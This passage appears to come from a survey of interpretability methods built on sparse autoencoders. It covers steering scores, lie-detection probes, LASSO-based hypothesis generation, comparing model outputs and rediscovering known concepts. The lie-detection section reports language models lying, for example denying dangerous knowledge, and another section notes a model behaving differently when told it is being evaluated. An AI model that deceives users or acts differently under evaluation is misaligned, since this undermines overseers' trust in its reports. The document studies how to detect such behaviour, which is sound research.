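3. In each run, take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and compute P = (1 − r/V)p, where r is its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary.
4. Subtract P without the increase from P with it.

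A latent for "hair" that steered well scored 0.81, while one that responds to the word "primary" and steered badly scored close to zero. Because the 20 tokens come from the latent itself, the score requires no labelled examples. It also doesn't test whether the latent produces the concept a researcher wants.

The table shows steering scores for Gemma-2-9B at two layers.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
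|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as reported in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, test repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in *AxBench* | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as reported in *AxBench* | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The reported two- to threefold improvement comes from comparing the third row with the first. The filter raised the score by a factor of only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31 relative to the repeated test in the second row. The rest of the improvement may come from different test instructions or from variation in the language model that graded the answers.

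The filter also removes concepts from the test. *AxBench* pairs each concept with one latent, so dropping the latent drops the concept, while the averages for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all 500. The result is therefore good evidence that one can predict which latents will steer well, and weaker evidence that an SAE can steer a model towards any concept a researcher chooses. Even so, some latents for known concepts steered about as well as a trained direction, which is hard to explain if SAEs are simply unsuited to known concepts. (Peng and colleagues cite this work and don't rule out such uses.)

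### Lie detection and the choice of labels

For some known concepts, the labels matter far more than the features. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared activations with SAE latents for detecting lies by language models. In one version, they asked Gemma-2-27B whether its last response was deceptive, filled in "No" as the answer, and trained a probe on the activations at the final token. The table shows this probe's AUROC after training on 1,000 examples from a different collection of lies, and after training on half of the test set and testing on the other half.

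| Kind of lie | Other lies: activations | Other lies: latents | Same lies: activations | Same lies: latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a claim about itself that it believes to be false | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has dangerous knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

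Replacing activations with latents changes the score by at most 0.03, while training on the right kind of lie raises it by 0.08 to 0.46. A standard probe on the activations of the reply itself did even worse on the last kind of lie, with an AUROC of 0.35, or 0.31 with latents. Both are below chance, so what the probe had learned from other lies led it to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies more often than not. Moustafa and colleagues tested SAE latents at only one layer and ran no significance tests, but the effect of the training data is much too large for either limitation to matter.

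### Selecting from raw coordinates

Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, tested whether an SAE helps when labels select a single feature. They used three small language models and three text classification tasks (emotion, news topic and film-review sentiment). For each class, they chose the best feature on 600 labelled texts and measured its AUROC on 1,200 others.

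Some of the features were latents from SAEs trained for the purpose. Others were raw coordinates, which are the model's final activations measured along the main axes of its output layer. The raw coordinates had a higher average AUROC than the latents in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.1838.

The 18 settings are not independent, because they cover nine combinations of model and task, each at two levels of SAE sparsity. The SAEs were also small, with 1,024 latents, and were trained on 2,400 texts per task, so the result may not hold for larger ones such as Gemma Scope's. The result still shows that a researcher with good labels should try the model's own coordinates before training an SAE. SAEs designed to reconstruct activations more faithfully were not consistently better at detecting the classes.

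### Generating hypotheses from an outcome

Movva and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2025 in a method for generating hypotheses from text. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. Train an SAE on whole-text embeddings, and encode every text as a set of latent values. This step uses no labels.
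2. Select the few latents that best predict an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline.
3. Show a language model texts that strongly activate each selected latent next to texts on which it is zero. Its description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

Step 2 often uses a regression called LASSO. If y is the outcome and zᵢ are the latents, it chooses coefficients bᵢ that minimise

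average of (y − b₀ − b₁z₁ − b₂z₂ − …)² + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + …).

The second term is an L1 penalty, and the selected latents are those whose coefficients it leaves nonzero. LASSO fits the latents together rather than ranking them individually, so a second latent for protests gets a nonzero coefficient only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

Peng and colleagues report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, prompting a language model, or selecting directly from the embeddings. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. In related work, Movva and others used human judgements of chatbot replies as the outcome, and found that people often preferred toxic replies and tended to reject replies that emphasised environmental sustainability.

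Hypothesis generation is still labelled selection, but the labels are for a known outcome instead of a concept. A latent unrelated to clicks gets a coefficient of about zero, just as a latent unrelated to a label gets a mean difference of about zero. Using outcome labels helps because nobody has to think of a concept such as protests in advance, and a website records clicks automatically. But the limit described at the start of this section still applies, so a researcher who studies clicks will not learn what makes headlines misleading.

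### Errors in the outcome and in the test

Random errors in a numerical outcome mainly increase the amount of data the researcher needs. In a yes-or-no outcome, they shrink the difference between the groups by the factor 1 − α − β, as before.

Systematic influences can create false hypotheses. Suppose two news outlets publish equally many headlines. The first gets 100 clicks on each and phrases 80% of them as questions, while the second gets 50 clicks on each and phrases 20% as questions. Headlines with questions average 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 clicks, and the others average 60, although questions make no difference within either outlet. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* proposes accounting for variables such as the outlet in step 2, so that their effects are not attributed to a latent for questions. This works only for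 variables that someone has recorded.

Errors can also enter after the selection. If the description in step 3 is wrong, the researcher tests the wrong hypothesis. The test needs texts marked for the concept, and a language model that marks them makes mistakes. The test should also use new texts, because some of the thousands of latents will predict the outcome by chance in the texts used for selection. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines this kind of hypothesis generation with formal statistical testing of many hypotheses at once.

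The outcome can also be who wrote a text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies features of language that distinguish AI-written text, and reports that they make strong classifiers. These labels can be completely accurate and still mislead if the texts differ in other ways. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues' latent distinguished ChatGPT texts by their final full stop.

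### Comparing collections of text

Sometimes a researcher needs to know only which collection a text came from. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this to find differences between the outputs of language models:

1. Run every text through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of its SAE's 65,536 latents become active. The texts can come from any model.
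2. For each latent, subtract the share of texts on which it is active in one collection from the share in the other. With several collections, subtract the highest share among the others.
3. Write new descriptions for the 200 latents with the largest differences, and have a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses.
4. Have a language model check every text for each hypothesised property, and compare how often it occurs in each collection.

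For example, if a latent is active on 30% of one model's replies and on 12% and 25% of two other models' replies, its score in step 2 is 5 percentage points.

They first tried the method on differences they already knew, between film genres and between tones of voice. GPT-5 rated how well the top five latents matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated. The averages were 0.75 and 0.8. They then compared Grok-4 with nine other models and found that it clarified ambiguities more often, by 20 percentage points. When told that it was being evaluated, Gemini 2.5 Flash used structured reasoning more often, by 19 points. On average, the differences were larger than those found by two methods that relied only on language models, which also used two to eight times as many tokens. (That figure leaves out the cost of training the SAE.)

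Since the researcher knows where every text came from, the labels start out free of errors. But the collections may differ in many ways. Jiang and colleagues gave the models the same prompts, which removes differences in topic but not in length, and longer replies give every latent more chances to become active.

Label errors return in step 4. Suppose 50% of the replies in both collections ask a clarifying question, but the language model that checks the replies misses 10% of those that do in one collection and 30% in the other. It will report 45% and 35%, a 10-point difference that doesn't exist. If it misses the same share in both, the error only makes a true difference look smaller.

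The list of latents can also have gaps. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the latents, possibly because Goodfire, which trained the SAE, had removed many that relate to harmful content. An auditor looking for harmful behaviour may need those latents.

### Searching without groups

Jiang and colleagues also looked for surprising combinations within a single collection, which requires no groups or outcome. For each pair of latents i and j, they computed

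log[p(i, j) / (p(i)p(j))] / (−log p(i, j)),

where p(i) is the share of texts on which latent i is active and p(i, j) is the share on which both are. The result is 1 if the two latents are always active together and 0 if they are independent. They kept pairs with a high value but dissimilar descriptions, because it would be no surprise to find that latents for dogs and pets occur together.

In one test of the method, researchers added ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the combinations. A language model that read the same texts found them on some attempts but not others, depending on the order of the texts. In internet comments, the method showed that offensive language often occurred with mentions of race, gender and religion.

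This is closer to discovery without labels than hypothesis generation is, but it still depends on the latents' descriptions. If a latent for emojis were wrongly described as being about Croatian, the filter would discard the pair as obvious.

### Rediscovering concepts that are already known

Researchers cannot check a discovery method against concepts that nobody knows, so they test it on known concepts whose labels they withhold during training. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on an image model's activations without using labels. They then took images in which people had marked every object and checked, for each kind of object, whether any latent was active on the parts of the image showing it.

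The table shows the average precision of the best latent for each kind of object, averaged over all kinds. Average precision is high when the parts of images that most activate the latent belong to that kind of object. The last column shows the share of kinds for which average precision reached 0.3.

| Method | Mean average precision | Share of kinds found |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (k-means) | 0.031 | 3% |
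| Principal component analysis | 0.093 | 8% |
| Standard SAE | 0.224 | 26% |
| Best SAE design | 0.389 | 58% |

SAEs did much better than the older methods, but even the best design had no adequate latent for 42% of the objects. On photographs of fish, it found seven of ten body parts and found common parts more reliably than rare ones.

The third test uses labels again. Some species of *Heliconius* butterfly have evolved to look almost identical. Beattie and colleagues took three such pairs and ranked latents by 2|AUROC − ½|, using only species labels. In each pair, the top latent corresponded to a trait that biologists already use to tell the two species apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing. An expert co-author judged that between three and five of the top five latents did so. For one latent, the most strongly activating image labelled as one species turned out to show the other. The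 ranking had worked despite this labelling error and helped reveal it.

These tests probably overstate how well the method would find unknown concepts, so the 58% rate for known objects may not hold for unknown ones. Biologists already know the traits that are common, conspicuous or easy to name, and the ones they have missed are more likely to be rare. The fish results suggest that an SAE will tend to miss rare traits too.

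The tests also can't evaluate a latent that matches no known trait. If two of the top five latents for a pair of butterflies match no recorded trait, they might represent new traits or reflect lighting or damage to the specimens. Only further work, such as examining new specimens, can determine which. Beattie and colleagues present their results as a check on the method and leave the discovery of new traits to future work.

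A match can also arise by chance, because the test uses labels to pick the best of 16,384 latents for each object. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs did almost as well as trained ones at classification with selected latents, so rediscovery tests should include a partly random SAE as a control. Repeating the search with another random seed would show whether a newly found latent appears again.

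### The two approaches side by side

| | Comparing labelled groups | Unsupervised discovery |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Examples labelled for a concept or an outcome, and a set of features to score | Many unlabelled inputs, an assumption such as sparsity, and a way to describe and sort the results |
| What it can find | Features whose activation differs between the groups, even if their descriptions are wrong | Concepts that nobody thought to label, if they are common enough in the data |
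| What it misses | Anything unrelated to the label, and the difference between properties that coincide on every example | Rare concepts, concepts that don't fit the assumption, and features with misleading descriptions |
| Where wrong labels do harm | In selecting features, and in any test that uses the same labels | In filtering by an outcome, and in checking the resulting hypotheses |
| How to check it | New examples with independently verified labels, groups matched on other properties, and steering tests for a causal role | Recovery of known concepts, random controls, repeated training with other seeds, and tests of each hypothesis on new data |
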